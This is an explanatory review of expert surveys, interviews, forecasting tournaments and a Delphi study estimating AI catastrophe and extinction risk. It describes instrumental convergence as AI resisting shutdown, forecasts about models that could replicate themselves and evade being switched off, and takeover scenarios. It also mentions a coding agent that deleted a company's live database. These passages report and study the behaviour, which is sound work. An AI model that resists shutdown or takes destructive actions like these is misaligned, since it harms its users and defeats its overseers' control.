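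Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms from safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal. A system built to cure a disease and a system built to make money would both fail if someone switched them off, so each would have a reason to prevent it. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew the term well or fairly well. In the abstract, Field mistakenly describes them as the only respondents who "had heard of" it. In the detailed results, 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the rest knew a little about it.

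Respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, were less likely to think we can always just turn an AI off. Of this group, 15 per cent thought so, compared with 41 per cent of the other respondents. Field concludes that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises.

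The data support a weaker conclusion, that unfamiliarity and low concern tend to occur together. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts statistically for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Part of the correlation may come from the safety researchers, who were about 9 per cent of the sample but were far more worried than everyone else and knew the vocabulary of their own field. Concern could also lead people to learn the term, just as it could have led some AI Impacts respondents to think more about advanced AI.

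Researchers can accept the idea of instrumental convergence without knowing the term. Fifty-one per cent of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, more than twice the share who knew the term well or fairly well.

To test cause and effect, Field ran an experiment within the survey, randomly assigning each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

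The experiment neither proves nor refutes the explanation that ignorance is the main obstacle. If it were, a good summary of the argument might shift at least some readers, but only 87 people got this far, about 22 for each text, and reading for less than five minutes is a poor substitute for knowing a field. Field suggests that opinions barely moved because the two worldviews are robust. That fits awkwardly with the claim that unfamiliarity lies behind the scepticism, because learning the terminology wouldn't change a robust worldview either. A randomised trial of a full course, with a follow-up months later, would be a much better test.

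### Interviews about automating AI research

Interviews can reveal reasons that answers on a five-point scale do not. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about AI that does AI research. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits. An AI that does AI research could help build a successor that is better at it, and the cycle might speed up until people could no longer follow it.

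Twenty of the 25 participants identified this automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would worsen every other AI risk by improving all capabilities at once. In 17 interviews, participants feared that regulators and other institutions would adapt too slowly.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automating research by steadily improving existing systems. Academics more often expected major obstacles, particularly in choosing which ideas to pursue. A doctoral student argued that a model would struggle to learn this skill from examples, because even experts can't predict which idea will transform a field.

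Participants offered several explanations for the split. Company staff had watched successive models overcome limits that sceptics had called fundamental, and their managers encouraged them to discuss what might come next. One academic said that raising the topic at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". But people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies have a financial interest in making big promises to investors. The interviews can't show whether the split comes from better evidence, self-selection or commercial pressure.

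In the UCL paper, O'Donovan and colleagues argue that uncertainty is greatest among the researchers closest to the technology, and that confidence grows with distance. In the interviews, by contrast, the people closest to the most advanced models were more confident than the academics about where the technology was going. But the two studies compare different groups. The UCL paper compares ordinary researchers with the famous few who dominate public debate, and most of its sample worked outside companies.

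The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 people. They found seven of the 25 participants through searches for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops on related subjects, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. They asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, but someone who had never thought about automated research was unlikely to be included. The interviewers also raised the subject themselves. None of the 51 categories that UCL drew from the answers in its blank box concerns AI that does AI research, although those answers were a year older.

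Although participants agreed about the danger, they were split on "red lines", limits on AI capabilities that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A forecasting researcher pointed out that the more concrete such a limit is, the less closely it tracks the danger people fear. Almost all participants favoured measures to make the companies' work more transparent. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, which draws on the interviews, Field (2026) writes that the companies increasingly treat better AI researchers as a top priority.

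### Asking people who already work on the risk

The highest estimate comes from the group with the strongest prior commitment to the issue. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, the organisers surveyed the people due to attend, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk and AI safety. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median estimate of the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25 per cent, and the mean was 34 per cent.

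The question did not specify AI as the cause, and at least one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant. One put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad in itself. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

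Critics objected mainly to the choice of participants. One argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, and had given them memos by prominent holders of those views before polling them. The critic said the organisers then presented the result as what leaders in the field believe, and guessed that the invited group represented about 30 per cent of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser conceded that the event selected for people concerned about existential risk, but said that attendees' votes had determined which memos got the most prominence and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading the memos. Another critic listed five schools of thought that the event might have missed, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought that about half of these were decently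 represented.

Choosing survey invitees more fairly would not remove the deeper selection effect. People rarely make a career of preventing a catastrophe they consider very unlikely, and those who worry more about present harms tend to join other communities. The safety community's median risk estimate is therefore almost bound to be high. It helps show what the community believes, but adds little independent evidence that the risk is high.

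Even in this selected group, estimates ran from 5 to 95 per cent. Some 73 per cent wanted the community to devote more resources to the danger of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. On the danger of AI itself taking over, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less. Almost all of that lean came from those who expected AGI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards spending more.

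Other surveys asked specialists in policy and security. The Council on Foreign Relations found its experts divided, 46 to 54 per cent, over whether only a few actors would still be able to develop frontier AI in 2035. Most respondents in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expected systems resembling AGI within a few years.

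| Population | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023: authors at leading AI venues | Probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome | Median 5% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024: 3,718 authors of AI-related papers | The one thing that most worries you about AI | 3.4% mentioned existential risk |
| Field: 111 academics, engineers and safety researchers | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agreed |
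| Field and colleagues, 2025: 25 researchers, many with a prior interest in the topic | Interview about AI that automates AI research | 20 placed it among the most severe and urgent AI risks |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026: 59 attendees | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25% |

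## Forecasting tournaments and adversarial collaboration on AI extinction risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, has run two projects in which participants, unlike survey respondents, had to defend their answers to people who disagreed. In each, forecasters with excellent records and specialists worried about AI spent weeks or months arguing about the chance that AI will destroy humanity. The two groups didn't change each other's minds much in either project.

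### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes them as two groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future". Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, which mostly concern world politics and rarely look more than two years ahead. The other 89 were experts, including published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study existential risk.

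The tournament had 172 questions and four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The second reward gave participants a reason to share good arguments, which they would do best to keep to themselves in an ordinary forecasting contest.

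The blogger Scott Alexander describes the hope behind this design in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Experts would bring knowledge, superforecasters would bring skill at prediction, and together they would converge on good estimates. On AI they did not. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give these medians:

| Outcome by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
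|---|---|---|
| AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was almost eight times that of the superforecasters. Experts also gave higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the difference was much larger for AI. But the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

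Critics doubted that the tournament was a fair test of persuasion. One participant said team discussion had dwindled, and another had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions.

### Eight weeks of structured argument

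The institute designed its next project partly to test these criticisms. The project, run in April and May 2023, was an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, to find what evidence would change their minds. Participants had to answer that question in numbers, unlike speakers in a public debate. Researchers who ran a Delphi study of AI risks have suggested the same method as a next step.

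Eleven participants were sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the institute expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended or approved the experts in this concerned group.

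The sceptics began by reading essays that argue for taking AI risk seriously. Everyone posted forecasts and reasons on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on the dispute. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, so the concerned group was more likely to have lacked time to understand the other side.

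All 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people are alive or the world economy is below $1 trillion a year. An AI permanently taking power from eight billion living people would not count, although it would count as disempowerment in the AI Impacts surveys.

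| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small convergence owed little to the other group's arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited how governments and the public responded to AI in the months after GPT-4's release. A fourth had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that leaves people alive. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54 to 0.46 per cent, mainly because the two most worried sceptics became less worried.

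Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in joint studies with opponents and found that about 34 per cent reported some change of belief, 24 per cent reported none, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Those scholars, however, could often cite results from their joint studies. The forecasters had no such results, so they looked for events by 2030 that could serve as evidence instead.

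### How to score a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. To rank them, the institute had to work out how much each answer would change people's estimates. Let U be a catastrophe caused by AI, and let Q be the event in the crux question. The estimates of anyone who is consistent must satisfy this rule:

P(U) = P(Q) × P(U|Q) + P(not Q) × P(U|not Q)

P(U|Q) is the chance of catastrophe if Q happens. Under the rule, a person's estimate today is the average of the two estimates they would hold after learning the answer, weighted by how likely each answer seems. The institute asked participants for P(U), P(Q) and P(U|Q), and calculated the remaining term.

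During a call, one sceptic made guesses that conflicted with this rule. They guessed that events in the next seven years had about a 50 per cent chance of changing their estimate, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. But if today's estimate is the average of all the possible later ones, it can't be expected to rise on balance. The sceptic concluded that their estimate was too low and multiplied it by ten.

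Now take two people, A and B, whose estimates obey the rule:

| | Chance of Q | Catastrophe, now | Catastrophe, if Q happens | Catastrophe, if Q does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| B | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Gap | | 19 points | 24.5 points | 9.5 points |

A's estimate before Q is settled is 20 percent (half of 30 plus half of 10), and B's is 1 percent (a tenth of 5.5 plus nine tenths of 0.5). If Q happens, both become more worried, but A's estimate rises by 10 points and B's by only 4.5, so the gap widens from 19 to 24.5 points. Evidence can therefore widen a dispute even when both people accept it and agree on whether it raises or lowers the risk. If Q does not happen, the gap shrinks to 9.5 points.

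To judge whether Q is a good crux overall, the institute needs a single probability for Q. A and B disagree about that too, so the institute takes the geometric mean of their odds. A's odds are 1 to 1 and B's are 1 to 9, which gives 1 to 3, or a 25 per cent chance. The expected gap between A and B is then 0.25 × 24.5 + 0.75 × 9.5 = 13.25 points. Q is a "convergent" crux because this is less than their current gap of 19 points, even though there is a 25 per cent chance that they will end up further apart.

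A and B each expect the other's estimate to change. A expects to stay at 20 per cent on average, but thinks Q is likely enough that B's estimate should rise to an average of 3 per cent. B expects to stay at 1 per cent and thinks A's estimate should fall to an average of 12 per cent.

The choice of measure also matters, because if Q happened, the gap between A's and B's estimates would widen in percentage points but shrink as a ratio, from 20 to about five and a half. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic scale because they think a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 per cent. Their "value of information" is how much one person can expect to learn about U from learning whether Q happened, and their "value of discrimination" is how much that knowledge can be expected to reduce disagreement between two people.

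### The best questions the participants found

The strongest crux was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade being switched off. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The median concerned participant put the chance of such a conclusion at 25 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 1 per cent. Pairing each of the eleven sceptics with each of the eleven concerned participants gives 121 pairs, and this question was the best crux for 49 of them.

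The example of Blake and Yael, the report's aliases for a sceptic and a concerned participant, shows how weak even the best crux was. Blake put the probability of catastrophe at 0.2 per cent and Yael put it at 22.9 per cent, a gap of 22.7 points. The gap would widen to 30.3 points if METR reported a positive finding and narrow to 19.2 if it did not. When each outcome is weighted by how likely the pair thought it was, the expected gap is only about one point smaller, a reduction of roughly 5 per cent.

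Most of the expected convergence comes from the scenario with no such finding by 2030, in which the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 to about 23 per cent. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1 per cent, but the sceptics considered it so unlikely that it adds little to the expected convergence. Some concerned participants would find it reassuring, since it would mean that testers were catching dangerous behaviour.

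Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put extinction from AI at 5 per cent or more, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If the researchers did so, the median concerned participant would drop to 6 per cent, while the median sceptic would not move. Of all the questions, the answer to the concerned group's would, in expectation, most widen the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably assumed that people whose reasoning they trust would have evidence to justify changing their minds, rather than simply planning to follow their peers.

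Several popular topics had little or no bearing on the disagreement. The median member of each group expected to keep the same estimate of extinction risk whether or not the American economy grew by 4 per cent a year to 2030, and whether or not the US government required tests before AI systems are deployed. Learning whether AI would solve new mathematical problems by 2030, which the concerned group thought 10 per cent likely and the sceptics 20 per cent, would have mattered only slightly more. If the participants predicted their own reactions correctly, recent mathematical results by AI should therefore have done little to settle the argument.

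Participants' estimates of how future events would change their views may be unreliable. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several then lowered their estimates because politicians had started to pay attention. The answers also changed with the time allowed. One question asked for the chance of existential catastrophe if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. The median concerned participant put it at 37 per cent with ten minutes to think and 17 per cent with an hour, which is lower than the group's estimate without any disasters.

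### Why the gap survived

Misunderstanding explains at most some of the disagreement. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments largely matched the opponents' own. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" is more accurate, because a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that human survival would require many things to go right.

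That omission matters because the omitted argument is the reverse of the sceptics' favourite one, which is that extinction would require many things to go wrong. If extinction takes five independent failures, each with a 50 per cent chance, its probability is about 3 per cent. But if survival takes five independent successes, each with a 50 per cent chance, the probability of extinction is about 97 per cent. Two people can do the same multiplication and reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what happens by default. Sceptics start from how slowly the world usually changes and how hard it would be to kill everyone, while the concerned start from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

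The groups also disagreed about timing. Both thought AI would very likely surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probability was 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned). But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected a long delay while engineers improved robots, businesses adopted the technology and people kept doing the tasks that machines could not yet do.

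The groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute extended the period to a thousand years and included lesser disasters. The question covered AI causing extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in typical well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| When such an outcome first occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
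| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Within the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The rows do not add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. The totals are similar despite a large disagreement about how bad the outcome would be, because the question puts miserable and dead populations in the same category. The medians for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 were 12 and 0.02 per cent.

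Some sceptics took the risk seriously despite their low estimates. One considered a 1 per cent risk high. Another thought that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance. For people who think this way, the dispute over probabilities may have little bearing on what governments should do.

The remaining disagreement was about evidence, with concerned participants giving weight to theoretical arguments with several steps and sceptics wanting to see AI systems behave dangerously. One commenter on the results attributed this less to temperament than to the burden of proof, because anyone who predicts an unprecedented event has to explain why the future will differ from the past. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, regardless of who has the burden of proof, and that failing to persuade people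 with excellent forecasting records is a very bad sign. The strength of that last point depends on how closely those records are linked to skill at judging extinction risk.

### What accuracy on short-range questions can show

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability each group had given to what AI actually achieved:

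| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On green technology, the experts were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also overestimated the growth of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. Experts expected faster change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less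 accurate on climate technology.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant was no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, which favours simple formulas. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's forecasts.

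The institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on short-range questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were close to zero. The short-range results therefore give no reason to trust one side's estimates of extinction risk over the other's.

The four results favour the experts on the pace of AI, but they are closer to one piece of evidence than four because they all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models.

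Waiting longer will help only a little to show which group is right. The experts' 3 per cent risk of extinction by AI this century leaves a 97 per cent chance of avoiding it, and the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent leaves a 99.62 per cent chance, so survival to 2100 would be almost equally expected on either view. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists, which experts gave a 9 per cent chance and superforecasters 1 per cent.

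Some successful forecasters do not share the tournament's low estimates. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* discusses the large gap between the estimates of the tournament's superforecasters and those of Samotsvety, another group of skilled forecasters. The commenter guesses that Samotsvety's members had thought about AI for longer and knew more about the technology.

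A single probability may also be a poor way to express what people know about the subject. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*. If one side is known to have a star and three others might have one, the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. Reporting both numbers, which CSET calls belief and plausibility, separates what the evidence supports from what it does not rule out. A sceptic who wants demonstrations may be reporting something close to the lower number, and a concerned participant something closer to the higher one. The institute asked participants for only one number, so its projects cannot show how much of the gap between the two groups comes from this difference.

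### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has polled AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters since the summer of 2025. It also polls members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which the institute published in June, covers answers from 20 April to 11 May.

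The panel's strict definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

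The experts' median date of 2050 for AGI assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition that a headline saying "experts expect AGI by 2050" would omit. Their median chance of AGI this century is 80 per cent, so an expert who holds both median views gives AGI by 2050 a 40 per cent chance. The experts' range is also wide, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, on the same assumption.

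Superforecasters now expect faster near-term AI progress than experts do. The panel forecast when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. Experts and superforecasters both expected AI to handle tasks of about three and a half hours at that success rate by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could already handle tasks of three hours and six minutes.

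The two groups have also moved closer together on how much AI will matter by 2040. The panel uses a ten-level scale on which credit cards are level 7, electricity is 8, agriculture is 9 and the rise of humans is 10. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The difference between the groups fell by about half in nine months. New evidence about AI may have done more to bring the groups together than the hours of argument in 2023 did, although this question is about AI's importance rather than its danger.

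Although the superforecasters expect more powerful AI, almost 70 per cent of them still thought AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5 per cent of the experts and 42 per cent of the public.

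## A three-round Delphi study of 24 AI risks

The Delphi method collects expert judgements without bringing the experts together. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, developed it in the 1950s. Each expert first answers alone and gives reasons. A facilitator then shows everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and the experts can revise their answers before the next round. Because the experts don't know who wrote what, a famous name carries no extra weight, and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

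In late 2025, researchers from the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech surveyed 272 experts on AI risk in three rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. These estimates are far higher than any group's in the persuasion tournament, partly because a financial loss can count as a catastrophe in this study.

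### Who sat on the panel

The team emailed people from a database of conference attendees, published authors and referrals, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. It also approached professional networks and opened a public form where people could nominate themselves. Panellists needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 826 people invited from the database or nominated by colleagues, 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey. The team could not track response rates for the professional networks or the public form.

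Seventy-nine per cent of the panellists whose region is known came from North America or Europe. Nine panellists worked at frontier AI companies and twelve in government.

The 24 risks come from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database compiled from earlier lists of AI risks. They range from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people were eligible to rate the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 to rate environmental harm.

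Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may have made the panel more worried than other experts. Panellists may also worry most about the risks they specialise in. This makes the ranking less reliable, because a different group rated each risk.

### What they rated

For each risk, panellists spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm. The scale describes each level in ten areas, including these three:

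| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No more than minor injuries | Under $10,000 | No more than slight irregularities |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
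| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global collapse of democracy |

Panellists did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team kept the second description short because a specific budget might have anchored people's answers, so panellists may have imagined quite different policies from one another.

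For each risk, they also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor are, such as developers and users, and how responsible each actor is for dealing with it. They also rated the vulnerability of 14 industries.

### What happened between rounds

The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, panellists saw charts of everyone's ratings, the anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. Their earlier answers were already filled in, so they only had to change the ones they no longer agreed with. In all, 214 people (79 per cent) completed all three rounds.

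A language model wrote at least some of the summaries. According to one summary, on AI pursuing its own goals, some panellists expected models to carry out sustained attacks on infrastructure by 2030, while others denied that AI has goals at all. A panellist replied that when a coding agent deletes a company's live database while working through its task list, it is pursuing a goal that conflicts with its user's, even if it did not form that goal as a person would.

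Saeri and colleagues do not report how far the ratings moved from round to round, but the published comments show that some panellists changed their minds. One had rated schools minimally vulnerable to failures among interacting AI systems, but moved to "highly vulnerable" after reading the other comments. Another raised their estimates of the harm from competition between developers. Others kept their ratings. A panellist who considered every kind of actor highly vulnerable to false information wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating."

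These examples can't show how common either reaction was, or whether people changed their answers because of an argument or because the chart showed them in a minority. Anonymity removes the pressure to agree with a senior colleague, but a chart of the majority view creates pressure to conform. The pre-filled answers encourage panellists to keep their answers, since leaving them alone takes no effort. A fairer test would show some panellists only the arguments and others only the chart, and compare how far each group moved.

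### The main results

The five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
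| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

The intervals show how much the averages might change with another panel of similar people, not whether such people are right.

The order of the five means little, because their severity scores lie within 0.05 points of each other. Risks with the same score can also have different chances of catastrophe. Someone who splits their points equally between "substantial" and "severe" gives a mean severity of 3.5, and so does someone who puts 75 points on "substantial" and 25 on "catastrophic". False information can therefore almost tie with weapons and cyberattacks despite a much lower chance of catastrophe.

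With pragmatic mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10 per cent for five risks. Three are in the table, and the others are environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). The estimate for competitive dynamics, in which a race between developers or states leads them to release unsafe systems, fell by ten percentage points. One panellist thought the industry could easily calm the race, for example if developers set up a jointly owned insurer and policed each other through it. But higher estimates also have more room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues cannot tell whether this one fell for that reason or because panellists thought the race was easier to fix.

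Panellists gave an average probability of one in five to a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities. A headline in International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) misreported this as a share of the panellists: "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities".

It is also a mistake to combine the 18 risks into a total chance of catastrophe. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against this because the categories overlap, so the same disaster can count under several of them. Treating the risks as independent, with a 10 per cent chance each, would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe. But an attack with a biological weapon designed by AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. It could also count under competitive dynamics if a rushed release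 had made it possible, and under governance failure if regulators had been too slow to prevent it. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calls competitive dynamics an "instrumental risk that creates other risks". One panellist gave governance failure a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe for the same reason.

### How much depends on the threshold

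The $100 billion threshold is easier to reach than it sounds, because losses can build up over five years. One argument in the comments on fraud, cyberattacks and false information was that AI-related losses already exceeded $20 billion a year, a fifth of the threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* cites nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would come to about $105 billion, though AI would be responsible for only part of it. Another panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, their lost pay alone would reach the threshold, even in a flourishing economy.

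Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a catastrophic outcome as "an event", which suggests a single disaster, but at least some panellists were thinking of ordinary crime adding up. Such answers can strongly affect an average. If ten out of 100 people put the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent because they think the threshold has already been passed, and the other 90 put it at 10 per cent, the mean is 18 per cent.

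The threshold was originally $10 billion. Six people who tested the survey found that too low, so the team raised it but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion. A loss of $50 billion fits neither level, and one panellist asked where to put it. The levels are also inconsistent across areas of harm. If $100 billion is as bad as a million deaths, each death equals a $100,000 loss, far less than governments usually assume when they weigh the costs of safety rules.

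Forecasts with other thresholds give some idea of the effect. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median forecast was a 62 per cent chance by 2050 and, if the event happens, a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives about a 15 per cent chance by 2031.

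| Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|
| One AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | About 15% by 2031 (from the Institute's medians) |
| Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion of losses or comparable intangible harm, from dangerous capabilities | 21.5% by 2030 (Delphi mean) |
| An AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | 0.08% by 2030 if AI progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid (the Institute's medians) |

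The Delphi estimate is higher than the first one even though its death threshold is 20,000 times higher. The Delphi panel may have been more pessimistic, and a mean is often higher than a median. The Delphi definition probably also contributes, because it includes accumulated losses and harms such as a worldwide loss of privacy. Panellists gave one probability for all ten areas of harm, so nobody can work out how much of the 21.5 per cent reflects the risk of mass death.

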